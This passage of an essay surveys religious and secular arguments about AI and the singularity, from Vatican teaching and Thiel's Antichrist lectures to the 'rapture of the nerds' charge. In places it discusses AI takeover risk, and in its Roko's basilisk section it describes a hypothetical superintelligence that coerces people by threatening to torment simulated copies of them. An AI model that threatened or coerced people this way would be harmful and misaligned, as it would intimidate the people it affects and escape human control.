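The Vatican weakens this position by also listing things machines cannot do. It says that AI cannot feel empathy, is confined to a logical and mathematical framework, and cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. Newer models could disprove any of these claims. The list also fits badly with the earlier claim about the unconscious patient. If a person who can do none of these things has full dignity, then a lack of abilities cannot be what disqualifies the machine. The Church can reply that the patient belongs to a kind of being that has these abilities by nature, even when illness prevents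 their use. That is a respectable position in philosophy, but whether a machine has dignity then depends entirely on what kind of thing it is, which makes the list irrelevant.

Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) has a similar difficulty. In a passage that an Indian newspaper reprinted as *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, he writes that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them, and that nobody yet understands the systems' internal workings. Soon afterwards he states without qualification that these systems have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. He cannot have learned this by examining systems that nobody understands, so he must be relying on the Christian account of the person. Readers who do not share that account may think the question is still open.

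Alan Turing answered a version of this objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper in which he proposed the Turing test. He imagined a critic who says that machines cannot think because God has given an immortal soul to every man and woman but to no machine. Turing said he was not much impressed by theological arguments, but he replied in the critic's own terms. He argued that the critic was limiting God's power, since God could presumably give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit. People who built a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children, because in both cases they would be making a home for a soul that God supplies. This is a good reply to the claim that God *could* not give a machine a soul, but it does not show that he would, and the Vatican's position requires only that he has not.

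### Salvation from death is not ours to engineer

Christians can object to the hope for what the Vatican calls "super-longevity" without thinking that death is good. Paul called death the last enemy, and the Vatican says people should rejoice that technology has "remedied countless evils". The objection is that people long for a life that death cannot end, and only communion with God, a gift that nobody can manufacture, would satisfy that longing. More years of the present life, however many, would therefore not be salvation.

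Pope Benedict XVI had made the argument at greater length in his encyclical *Spe Salvi* (2007). He thought that living this way forever would seem more like a curse than a gift, and that people who want eternal life want something they cannot quite picture. He also traced the belief that science will redeem humanity to Francis Bacon, and answered that love, rather than science, redeems people.

Simple arithmetic supports part of this objection. If medicine abolished ageing but each person still had a one in 2,000 chance every year of dying by accident or violence, the average life would be about 2,000 years, and fewer than one person in a hundred would reach 10,000. Uploaded minds could keep spare copies, but they would still depend on machines, power and a civilisation to maintain them. People would live much longer but would not be immortal, despite *Time*'s phrase "Year Man Becomes Immortal".

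Advocates fairly reply that medicine only postpones death, and nobody refuses penicillin on that account. Yudkowsky asks why life should stop being good at some critical age, but this does not answer Benedict, who could accept a cure for ageing as good medicine and still say that a cured person would need saving. The dispute is sharper with someone who wants the cure instead of God. Some Christians have even thought that raising the dead was a human task. Nikolai Fedorov, a devout Russian librarian who died in 1903, argued that people had a duty to use science to bring all their ancestors back to life, and that God meant to raise the dead this way.

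### The body is part of the person

Many transhumanists hope to copy their minds into computers, but the Vatican teaches that body and soul together form a single human nature. An upload would preserve a pattern of information taken from a person's brain, without the body. If the Vatican is right about what a person is, the upload would not be that person, who would have died. The Vatican does not state this conclusion, but it does say that transhumanists and posthumanists treat the body more as an obstacle than as part of who someone is.

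Kurzweil replies that a person is a pattern. The body replaces most of its atoms over time and people do not think they have died, so what lasts must be the arrangement. If a surgeon replaced one brain cell with a device that behaved in exactly the same way, the patient would surely be the same person. If the surgeon repeated this tens of billions of times, at no step would it seem right to say that the patient had just died.

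That argument works best for slow replacement. It works much less well for a scan that leaves the original brain alive, because there are then two candidates for being the same person, and the one with the original brain will still die. This worry doesn't depend on theology, and some secular philosophers hold that human beings are animals and stay with their bodies.

The Christian theologian Thomas Aquinas thought that the soul survives death, in a condition contrary to its nature, until God raises the body. An advocate of mind uploading might ask why God can restore a person in a remade body and an engineer cannot. The traditional Christian answer is that the soul preserves the person between death and resurrection, and a copied file has no equivalent. This answer is consistent, but it depends on a soul that the advocate does not believe in.

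The objection concerns uploading people, which some of Vinge's readers hoped to do once a superhuman computer existed. It does not apply to most of what Vinge forecast, since people could build such a computer without uploading anyone.

### Handing judgement to machines abandons responsibility

Like Kaczynski, the Vatican worries about leaving decisions to machines, but its argument starts from moral responsibility. It holds that only a person with freedom and a conscience can be morally responsible, and that a machine has neither. If a machine makes a decision and no person answers for it, nobody is responsible for what follows. The Vatican therefore concludes that a human being must remain answerable for every decision in which AI plays a part. It quotes the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it unworthy of people to transfer their responsibility to a machine.

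Leo XIV applied this to current politics in an address to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* reports that he opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because people harmed by them would then have to confront "a faceless entity". He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always be under informed human oversight. The newsletter Letters from Leo connects the phrase "faceless entity" with Megan Garcia, the Florida mother who sued Character.AI over her son's death and whom the pope had met a year earlier. If the law treated a chatbot as a person, a company could blame the chatbot for the harm.

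Leo's legal argument is strong, although narrower than the theological one. He objects to using AI personhood to shield makers from liability, and that objection would be sound even if some future machine could suffer. A country could, for example, give an AI system some protection from cruelty and still hold its maker liable for everything it did.

The secular reply to the wider objection is that people are also responsible for choosing not to use a program with better judgement than their own. Suppose a program misses ten tumours in a thousand and a doctor working alone misses twenty. A hospital that rejects the program to preserve the doctor's responsibility is responsible for the ten extra tumours missed. The Vatican can accept this, since it allows people to use AI and asks only that somebody remain accountable for the result.

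The rule that a person must be accountable for a machine's decisions becomes harder to uphold as the machine gets better. A doctor can check a program's reading of a scan, but nobody could check the plans of a machine that outthinks every human expert, so an official who signed them would be accountable in name only. Taking the rule seriously would then mean refusing to build such a machine, or at least refusing to let it decide anything important. Two American evangelical leaders, Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore, came close to that conclusion in a letter to President Trump in May 2025. They supported the rapid development of tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control.

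In 2025 the Vatican wrote that AI's possible threat to human survival deserved serious attention, but that misuse by malicious people was more pressing. In October 2026 it held a joint meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which had organised a statement against superintelligence. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Stuart Russell told the meeting that the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and admit that success could well kill everyone. The pope asked for institutions that could act on that forecast, but he did not endorse it, and in his encyclical he disclaims any definitive opinion on such specific questions.

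### If the singularity never comes

A Christian can hold all five objections without an opinion on whether the singularity will arrive in 2045, because none of them is a forecast. The objections to idolatry, to treating machines as persons and to handing over judgement apply to chatbots that already exist. The objection to idolatry may even become stronger if progress stalls, because people would then have trusted in something that never arrived.

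The objections about death and the body are criticisms of the hope of stopping ageing or copying a mind. If nobody ever learns to do either, there would be no practice to condemn, but a preacher could still tell people that they were hoping for the wrong thing. Rodriguez and Moore's call to stop one kind of machine, by contrast, makes sense only if somebody might build it.

These objections do not depend on what machines can do, so no achievement by a machine could count against them, and advocates of the singularity may reasonably call them statements of faith. The claims about responsibility are the exception, because people who don't share the faith can check whether anyone is accountable for a given system.

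### Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist views

Outside Christianity, no single authority is comparable to the Vatican. Scholars in other traditions start from different questions and have discussed AI in general more often than superintelligence.

Jewish tradition had stories about artificial people long before computers. In the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer, and tells him to return to his dust. The story does not treat creating the man as a sin. Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi, who died in 1718, later considered whether such an artificial man, or golem, could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. He decided that it could not, partly because Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed something that could serve a sacred purpose. His son Jacob Emden told of an ancestor whose golem kept growing until its maker, afraid that it would destroy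 the world, removed the holy name that gave it life. This fear resembles the modern worry about losing control of machines, although Rabbi Zeira's test of speech would no longer be enough to identify an artificial person, because machines can now converse.

For Muslims, putting anything beside God is *shirk*, the gravest of sins, so the idolatry objection applies almost unchanged. In the Qur'an, the heavens, the earth and the mountains refuse a trust that God offers them, and human beings take it up. Muslim writers often read this trust as the burden of moral responsibility, which a person cannot pass on to a tool. Jurists have spent more time on the practical question of whether a machine may issue a religious ruling, and many say that it may help a scholar find texts but may not replace him.

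Buddhists do not believe in a creator who set people apart by making them in his image. In conversations published as *Gentle Bridges* (1992), the Dalai Lama would not rule out that a stream of consciousness might enter a computer if the physical conditions and the karma were right. Buddhist teaching gives more reason to object to uploading, though the reason is the opposite of the Vatican's. It holds that there is no permanent self to save and that clinging to one is a cause of suffering, so copying oneself into a machine might only prolong that suffering. Some researchers have drawn on Buddhism to describe what a superhuman mind should be like. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), by Thomas Doctor, Michael Levin and colleagues, takes the bodhisattva's vow to relieve the suffering of all beings as a model for designing intelligence.

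In 2023 Jewish and Muslim representatives signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican had launched with Microsoft and IBM in 2020. Buddhists and others signed it in Hiroshima in 2024. Its principles include transparency, fairness and accountability, which believers in all these traditions can support whether or not they agree about the soul.

### Believers who want to build

Some religious people welcome the technologies. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, holds that science and technology are among the means God has ordained for people to achieve immortality and resurrection. This idea is easier for Latter-day Saints to accept than for most Christians, because Joseph Smith taught that human beings can become like God. The Christian Transhumanist Association, whose members come from various churches, believes that Christ calls people to help renew creation, including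 by working against illness, hunger and death.

Religious defenders of the singularity mainly argue that God usually works through human effort. Christians pray for the sick and also build hospitals, and they don't accuse surgeons of usurping God. This is a good answer to the claim that seeking a much longer life is impious in itself. It gives weaker support to the idea that any particular machine is one of God's means, because people can say that about anything they already want to build.

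In November 2025 the pope told the Builders AI Forum, a meeting of Catholic technologists in Rome, that innovation could be a way of sharing in God's act of creation. He added that "every design choice expresses a vision of humanity" (Catholic News Agency, 2025). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mocked this message online, then deleted his post after others in the technology industry objected.

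Pat Gelsinger, a Protestant and the former head of the chip-maker Intel, now works on AI for churches. He has described his life's mission as building technology that improves everyone's life and hastens Christ's return. This view contrasts sharply with the usual religious suspicion, though his products are aids for ministers and congregations and are far from an intelligence explosion.

### Thiel and the Antichrist

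Peter Thiel accuses those who would restrain technology of preparing the way for the Antichrist, who in Christian teaching opposes Christ before the Second Coming. Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, and was once a major donor to Yudkowsky's institute. In 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco for ACTS 17 Collective, a group that promotes Christianity in the technology industry. He took the series to Rome in March 2026 and, according to the National Catholic Reporter, published an essay called "The Pope and the Antichrist" in the journal *First Things* on 13 July.

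His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The Antichrist, who may be a system of government and not a person, will rule the whole world.
2. He will win power by promising safety, since Paul warned of sudden destruction when people are saying "peace and safety".
3. Today people most want to be safe from AI, climate change and nuclear war, and a world government could claim to protect them from all three.
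4. People who call for global control of technology are therefore helping him, whatever they intend.

Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes Thiel as saying that in this century "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". Yudkowsky and Bostrom both began as transhumanists, and neither wants to stop all science.

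The fourth step of Thiel's argument does not follow. A tyrant would promise safety, but promising safety doesn't show that someone serves a tyrant, since doctors and fire brigades promise it too. Thiel also relies on the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, whose 1900 story describes an Antichrist admired everywhere for bringing peace and ending hunger. This matches the second step well. But Solovyov's ruler has a magician at his side who has mastered the latest Western science and can call down fire from the sky, so he is not a Luddite. The Christians in the story recognise him because he cannot confess faith in Christ when an old monk asks him to, not because of his policies.

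Catholic institutions kept their distance from Peter Thiel's Rome lectures on the Antichrist. The pontifical university where Pope Leo XIV studied denied reports that it would host them (Lamb, *Peter Thiel’s secret lectures on Antichrist in Rome spark debate*, 2026). Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan who signed the superintelligence statement, called Thiel a heretic in an essay (Patheos, *Peter Thiel’s Political & Theological Vision*, 2026) and compared his plan to a "theological regime change" (e-flux, *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, 2026).

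Thiel told readers of *First Things* that he talks about the Antichrist chiefly because nobody else does, in a passage quoted in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026). The theologian Douglas Farrow calls this untrue in *Corrupting the Katechon*, and David Gibson of Fordham University agrees. RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* summarises Gibson's view that the end times may be the central impulse of American Christianity, and that Thiel's version is a fairly standard evangelical one apart from its Greek and footnotes. Gibson also thinks Thiel misreads Benedict XVI, who was writing about the future of the Church, not predicting that the end was near.

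James Martin, an American Jesuit, gave the simplest reply. He told The Advocate that Christians should ignore predictions about the end because Jesus said that even he did not know when it would come. Thiel has some support in Christian tradition. In a Hoover Institution interview, he agreed with John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century theologian and later cardinal, that believers have a duty to watch for the signs. But that duty does not entitle anyone to name suspects, and Thiel has named several, including, according to RELEVANT, the late Pope Francis as a possibility.

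The Week's *Religion* quotes Matthew Avery Sutton, a historian of American religion, as warning that once people see their opponents as agents of Satan, compromise becomes "complicity" and violence can begin to look holy. Thiel has not called for violence, and he declined to give his audience any formula for resisting the Antichrist. Even so, calling a living person a legionnaire of the Antichrist is much more dangerous than calling him a Luddite.

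Fortune (2026) pointed out that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. He has an obvious interest, since Palantir sells the kind of software that a world government would need, and the columnist Ross Douthat has put that to him. Thiel could still be right about the danger, because a worldwide halt to AI would need inspectors with real power over governments and companies. People who want a halt should explain to the public who would oversee those inspectors.

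Leo XIV, whom Thiel has called a "useful idiot" for the Chinese Communist Party, gave part of an answer in the October speech. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight, and ways for people to challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. An oversight body of that kind would limit the builders of AI, and if the people it affects could also challenge its decisions, it would have little in common with the ruler Thiel describes.

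## The claim that belief in the singularity is a religion

The Vatican fears that people will come to worship a machine. Other critics, many of them atheists, think that believers in the singularity already have a religion without realizing it. They usually mean this as an insult. Observational Epidemiology (2019), a blog, quoted an essay by Joi Ito, then head of MIT's Media Lab, that described the singularity as "some sort of saviour or judgment day". A reader objected to using "religion" as a synonym for irrational belief, and the blogger agreed.

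The insult that belief in the singularity is a religion conflates two arguments. The descriptive argument is that the idea took its structure from religion. The debunking argument is that the idea is therefore false, or at least that nobody has good reason to believe it. A person can accept the first argument and reject the second.

### How a joke became a dismissal

The phrase "the Rapture for nerds", from Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division*, alludes to the belief of some Protestants that Christ will suddenly take the faithful up to heaven before or during the end times. MacLeod usually gets the credit, though the joke is obvious enough that someone may have made it before him.

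In MacLeod's novel, the nerds turn out to be right. Damien Sullivan, the early critic of Vinge's horizon claim, pointed out in a Usenet discussion, *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* (2005), that they had their Rapture and remained conscious instead of turning into "zombie programs". The heroine later bombards them with comets. Robin Hanson, an economist on the Extropians' mailing list, saw that MacLeod was mocking people like him. "People like us are clearly the bad guys in the book," he wrote in *MacLeod's Cassini Division* (2000). The original joke was about people who look forward to a singularity, and it did not imply that a singularity would not happen.

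Later writers used the phrase without the plot. The novelist Cory Doctorow, in a 2007 column for the science-fiction magazine Locus, called it an apt description of a "progressive apocalypse", in which people have so much progress that they run out of it. A year later Glenn Zorpette used "the rapture of the geeks" in *Waiting for the Rapture*, his introduction to the *IEEE Spectrum* special issue. In the same issue the science journalist John Horgan wrote, "The singularity is a religious rather than a scientific vision." Critics have quoted the passage ever since, and The Dish's *The Singularity* reprinted it. Horgan found the yearning for transcendence understandable, but thought that engineers should work on poverty, disease and climate change instead of indulging in "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies".

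Horgan's complaint about priorities depends on his claim that the singularity is a fantasy. If a machine smarter than people were likely within a few decades, it would affect every problem on his list, for better or worse, and working on it would not be an escape from them.

By 2009 the comparison was common. Carl Zimmer, who attended a conference on the singularity in New York that year, wrote in Scientific American that its promises of a "technorapture" seemed made to bring out the worst in sceptics like him. In 2012 Doctorow and Charles Stross used the comparison as the title of a comic novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Stross had written some of the best-known fiction about the singularity, but in a 2018 talk, *dude you broke the future*, he rejected the idea as a way to explain the world. He described himself as a vehement atheist and said that if something looks like a religion, it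 probably is one.

### Lanier's belief system

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made the charge before most of these writers and argued it more fully. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) divided a creed he called "cybernetic totalism" into six beliefs. The early ones are philosophical claims that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are nothing more than such patterns, and that subjective experience is an illusion or does not matter. The last is an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world, in which computers overwhelm everything else and change the nature of life on Earth, perhaps around 2020.

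He thought that people in his profession no longer noticed the early beliefs, and that the eschatology seemed to follow from them. He thought the mistake was to reason from ideal computers to real ones, which break for reasons people cannot always analyse and which are hard to improve. He also thought the creed was already doing harm, because people who believe that machines are becoming intelligent put up with bad software and lower their own standards to suit it. His example was Americans who borrow money they do not need because a credit-rating program rewards them for borrowing.

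Lanier acknowledged that his own position also rested on faith. He imagined each person drawing a "circle of empathy" around the things that deserve moral consideration. He left computers out of his, but said that no argument could settle whether they belong inside. This is a more modest claim than the one people usually take from the essay, because it treats both sides of the question about machine minds as resting on faith.

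Extropians and their associates disagreed about Lanier's essay. On the Extropians' list, Dan Fabulich called it "a fantastically good piece of work". An editor at the Foresight Institute gave a summary that the editor admitted was uncharitable: "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded". In *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, Ray Kurzweil agreed with Lanier that subjective experience is real and important but disputed nearly everything else.

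Ten years later Lanier offered a motive. In a *New York Times* article, reproduced in part in *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity* (2010) on the blog The Frailest Thing, he wrote that computer scientists are as terrified by the human condition as anyone, and that the technical elite wants an answer to death. He concluded that "a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture" had appeared (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI*). The same blog observes that the religion is older than Lanier thought, since the historian David Noble had already traced what he called the religion of technology back to the Middle Ages.

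### The Rapture and the singularity, feature by feature

The most detailed comparison came from Wesley Smith, an American lawyer and critic of transhumanism. On 20 May 2011, people were joking about Harold Camping, a radio preacher who had predicted the Rapture for the next day. Smith noticed that the magazines mocking Camping had treated the singularity with respect. In *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, published in First Things, he listed eight similarities and told transhumanists who laughed at Camping that their own beliefs were open to the same ridicule.

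Smith began with the date, since believers expect both the singularity and the Rapture at a particular moment, and here the likeness is close. Most believers in the Rapture refuse to name a day, because Jesus said that nobody knows it, but popular writers have come near to doing so. Hal Lindsey's best-seller *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) suggested that the end might come within forty years or so of the founding of Israel in 1948. In 2010, 41 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they expected Jesus to return by 2050, five years after Kurzweil's date. Kurzweil, however, took his date from a curve that anyone can compare with the actual speed of computers along the way, whereas Camping's followers could not check his prediction until 22 May.

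The plainest difference between the Rapture and the singularity is that God brings about the Rapture, which people can neither cause nor prevent, while engineers would have to build the singularity. The difference shrinks in practice, because many enthusiasts, including Kurzweil, talk as if no war, ban or run of incompetence could stop the engineers. Yudkowsky never talked this way, since he spent his youth trying to bring the singularity about and now tries to prevent it.

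The Rapture saves people for what they believe. An advocate of the singularity would say that a superintelligence able to cure ageing could cure a sceptic as easily as a supporter, and Yudkowsky's principles of 2000 ruled out a singularity that served only insiders. Advocates hope for this equal treatment, but the theory doesn't imply it. Hans Moravec expected that people who lingered on Earth might be "eaten" by faster minds that wanted their matter. If a singularity did leave people behind, who was left behind would probably depend on money or luck far more than on belief.

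Christian prophecy and the singularity are most alike in their promise of immortal bodies. Paul wrote that the dead would rise imperishable and the living be changed "in the twinkling of an eye", and Lindsey promised readers unhappy with their looks a glorious new body. Kurzweil promises virtual bodies, and both he and Moravec have written that future machines might recreate the dead in simulation. Smith also compared Isaiah's wolf and lamb to the wish of some transhumanists to enhance animals until they can make moral choices and stop killing one another. These parallels apply to Kurzweil's and Moravec's version of the singularity. Good's intelligence explosion involves no new bodies or resurrection, and Vinge thought the event might kill everyone.

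Smith's weakest point is about evidence. He said that belief in the singularity meets the definition of faith in the Letter to the Hebrews, "the substance of things hoped for, the evidence of things not seen". But a farmer's belief in next year's harvest also meets it, because every forecast is about things not seen. A belief is a forecast rather than a creed if its holder would give it up when events contradicted it.

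Unlike believers in the Rapture, who must accept Christ and be ready, believers in the singularity have no agreed duties. Kurzweil takes supplements to live long enough, Yudkowsky asked for activism, and most believers do nothing. A blog post titled *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* (2026) objects that people who forecast the end of humanity within a few years are living as they did twenty years ago. It also says that Christians who truly expected heaven would look forward to dying. The claim about the forecasters is not quite true, since some have given up careers or gone to jail for blocking doors. In any case, people who expect a disaster that they cannot affect have little reason to live differently, so their habits are poor evidence about whether it is coming.

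### What scholars of religion have found

Robert Geraci, an American professor of religious studies, has made the fullest case for the descriptive argument. He calls the ideas of Moravec, Kurzweil and a few others "Apocalyptic AI", and mainly compares their popular books with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. Geraci (2010) argues in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that both groups of writers feel alienated from the present world, which the ancient writers blamed on sin and oppression and the modern ones blame on a body that learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. Both expect a new world soon, whose inhabitants will have purified bodies, and regard this outcome as guaranteed, by God in one case and by evolution in the other.

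Geraci also looked for believers by surveying robot hobbyists, recruited through robots.net and elsewhere, and 30 per cent said they had read at least one of these books. This is weaker evidence of influence than he suggests, because hobbyists who answer a survey are probably keener readers than those who don't, and reading a book is not the same as believing it. He also counts the *IEEE Spectrum* issue as a sign of the movement's growth, though most of its contributors rejected the singularity or thought it very far off. He quotes Lanier, who had written that singularity books were as common in computer science departments as Rapture pictures in evangelical bookshops. But when Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

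Geraci's best evidence comes from Japan, where people with a different religious background thought about the same machines. In Shinto, spiritual power can inhabit rocks, trees and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests often performed rites for the early robots installed in Japanese factories. When Makoto Nishimura exhibited a golden automaton that resembled a Buddhist sculpture in 1928, some visitors prayed to it. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, though he has also said that nobody can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Japanese writers welcomed robots into the existing world, and Geraci found little there of the American story in which people leave their bodies behind. If technology alone produced that story, it should have appeared in Japan too.

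James Hughes, a sociologist and leading transhumanist, agrees that the idea has religious ancestors but gives a different history of it. *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) starts with Gilgamesh's search for immortality and a Buddhist text that promises a just kingdom whose people will live for 80,000 years. Francis Bacon then turned such hopes into a research programme in *New Atlantis* (1626), in which scientists work to prolong life and restore youth, and Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet continued it. Hughes sees the singularity as one modern form of millenarianism, the expectation of an imminent, total and collective transformation of the world.

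Geraci thinks the pattern is Judaeo-Christian, which would mean that believers in the singularity borrowed it. Hughes thinks people everywhere have wanted to escape death and injustice. If so, the singularity and the Rapture may be separate answers to the same wish, and their resemblance is little evidence of borrowing. The Japanese evidence supports Geraci on the form of the story, but Hughes seems right that the wish is found everywhere.

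Hughes also criticized some of his fellow transhumanists more harshly than most outsiders do. He thought most Singularitarians had a "Left Behind" expectation, a reference to the novels about people who miss the Rapture, and believed that they and other well-connected technologists would be among the lucky ones. He called Yudkowsky's institute "messianic" and its plan to build a protective superintelligence a form of magical thinking. He also recorded a reply from Wikipedia, which he supposed a Singularitarian had added. According to that passage, the singularity and the Rapture both involve transcendence and the end of an age, but they differ in ways including that people would cause the singularity, that its outcome is uncertain, and that nobody takes revenge on unbelievers.

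A good deal of this scholarship is about science fiction. *There and Back Again*, an article in the journal *Implicit Religion*, names Stross and Doctorow as novelists who make transhumanist salvation seem normal. But both men had joked about the Rapture, and Stross later rejected the singularity because it looked like a religion, so the novels are weak evidence of what they believed. The British anthropologist Beth Singler studied how Stross and Doctorow's comic novel treats ordinary religion. She found that in some of these futures religion survives as a vestige, like an appendix, after humanity has purified itself of superstition. The people who tell such stories believe they have left religion behind.

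### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted a thought experiment to LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky had founded for people who wanted to reason better. It goes roughly like this:

1. A future superintelligence that wants to do as much good as possible would want to have existed sooner, since every day of delay costs lives.
2. It could have existed sooner if more people had worked or given money to create it.
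3. It therefore has a reason to punish people who knew this and did not help, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them, because people who foresee the punishment will help.
4. Anybody who has read the argument now knows, and so is at risk.

The idea was later named after the basilisk, a mythical reptile that kills anyone who looks at it. Yudkowsky reacted furiously, deleted the post and banned the topic for years, which made the idea famous. Some readers reported distress.

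The third step is the weak one, because once the machine exists, tormenting people cannot make it exist any earlier, so it would gain nothing. The argument depends on an unusual decision theory, in which a machine should carry out a threat because people long ago might have predicted that it would. Even then, the threat works only on people who give in to it, so the machine has no reason to threaten someone who ignores such threats.

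In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler examined how this argument draws on older religious ones and how people reacted to it in forum posts, Reddit threads and press reports. The obvious precedent is Pascal's wager. Pascal reasoned that any chance of an infinite reward justifies the finite sacrifice of believing in God. Roko's version replaces the promise of heaven with the threat of punishment for not helping to build a future machine. If p is the chance that the machine will exist, T is the severity of the torment and c is the sacrifice that helping requires, then helping is worthwhile whenever p × T is greater than c, and T can be as large as one likes. Both arguments face the same objection. In Roko's case, a different machine might punish everyone who helped to build the first, and if that is equally likely, the two threats cancel out.

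Singler concluded that expecting the singularity to be a being with wishes of its own can count as implicit religion, a scholarly term for commitments that work like religion but aren't called one. She found this significant because the community claimed to be perfecting human rationality and looked down on believers in God. The case is good evidence that people who reject religion can rebuild one of its arguments without meaning to, but poor evidence about how most of them think. One user wrote the post, and Yudkowsky, the community's founder, suppressed it. He later said that he had never thought the argument correct and had deleted it because it was wrong to spread an idea that might harm its readers.

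### Does it matter where the idea came from?

The debunking argument has four steps, though critics seldom write them all out:

1. People believe in the singularity because they fear death and want to be rescued from it.
2. A belief that comes from a wish would appear whether or not it was true.
3. The singularity has no adequate support apart from that wish.
4. The belief is therefore false, or at least unjustified.

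The stronger conclusion, that the belief is false, does not follow. Suppose somebody thinks the chance of a singularity is 10 per cent, and raises it to 30 because so many clever people expect one. If he learns that fear of death would have made them expect one whether or not it was likely, their opinion is not evidence, and he should go back to 10 per cent. But he has no reason to go lower. Rejecting an idea because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy.

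The logician Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues argued a more careful version of the claim in *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012), that the belief is unjustified whether or not the singularity happens. They compared the singularity with miracles, as events that are weighty, unseen and distant in time, and asked whether its believers had either a rigorous argument or solid empirical evidence. They concluded that the believers had neither and were relying on faith alone.

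Advocates have replied to this claim. The blogger Steven Kaas titled his answer "Rapture of the Nerds, Not". Singularity Utopia (2011), in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, called the singularity the opposite of religion because belief in it rests on confidence in human skill and science instead of supernatural powers. This answers the charge of believing in miracles, but people can also have too much confidence in human skill.

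A better reply is that the singularity has a proposed mechanism. Good described what would cause an intelligence explosion, and people can test his unstated premise about how quickly improvements get harder. Nobody has proposed a comparable test for the Rapture. This answers the third step, but only for the intelligence explosion, because no one has a mechanism for resurrecting the dead beyond a hope about future computers.

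Advocates also point out that they predict disaster as readily as rescue. Someone looking for comfort would be unlikely to choose Yudkowsky's present forecast. This weakens the first step, but it doesn't make the idea any less like a religion, since religious apocalypses have always included damnation. A forecaster of doom may also get other satisfactions, such as knowing a secret that matters more than anything else. Critics can revise the first step to include these satisfactions, but if any forecast, hopeful or terrible, counts as wish fulfilment, the step no longer explains why people believe one thing and not another.

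Zorpette's debunking is the best in the literature because it focuses on the timetable. He accepted that the brain is a kind of computer and that machines will probably be conscious one day, but he was suspicious that forecasters placed the singularity inside a period "so conveniently short" that they might live for ever themselves. A singularity 400 years from now would not help someone who is afraid of dying, but Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, the year he forecast for it.

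In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the suspicion that forecasters' dates for human-level AI reflect a wish to live for ever. From a collection of forecasts going back to the 1950s, they took the 95 that gave a usable date and compared each date with the forecaster's life expectancy. The dates did not cluster just before the forecasters' expected deaths, so the wish to live for ever does not seem to have set them. But over a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made, and sceptics were right that the dates were unreliable for half a century.

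### What progress has done to the charge of pure faith

In 2000 Lanier wrote that humans had given "absolutely no evidence" of being able to write software that could start a chain of self-improving machines. That was a fair summary at the time, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

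A forecast backed by evidence of this sort may be wrong, but it no longer rests on faith alone. A company could double its pace once and then level off, so a doubling is not a runaway. Ito's version of the S-curve objection, which uses the example of a pandemic that runs its course, remains open until someone sees growth slow. But people can now argue about measurements, which Bringsjord and his colleagues thought believers lacked.

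In 2018 Stross saw little sign of human-like AI and expected tools that defy human comprehension, no more like human intelligence than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull. This has held up in part, since today's systems are strange and their makers do not fully understand them. But a 737 flies faster than a seagull and carries far more, and Good's argument requires only machines that are better than people at designing machines, even if they do not think like people.

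Progress in AI has not produced comparable evidence for the other beliefs about the singularity. Nobody has uploaded a human mind or brought back anyone who has died. A person who expects these things because AI can now write software is treating evidence for one belief as evidence for all of them, as the critics said.

### What counts as a religion

The descriptive argument depends on the definition of religion. The Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor defined it as belief in spiritual beings. Belief in the singularity fails that test, since its advocates expect machines made of matter. In 2007 Hughes helped run a survey of the World Transhumanist Association, which had about 5,000 members. More than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention, and about two thirds called themselves atheist, agnostic or something similar. The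 rest, including the 8 per cent who were Christian, claimed some kind of religion or spirituality, so transhumanism had evidently not replaced religion for them.

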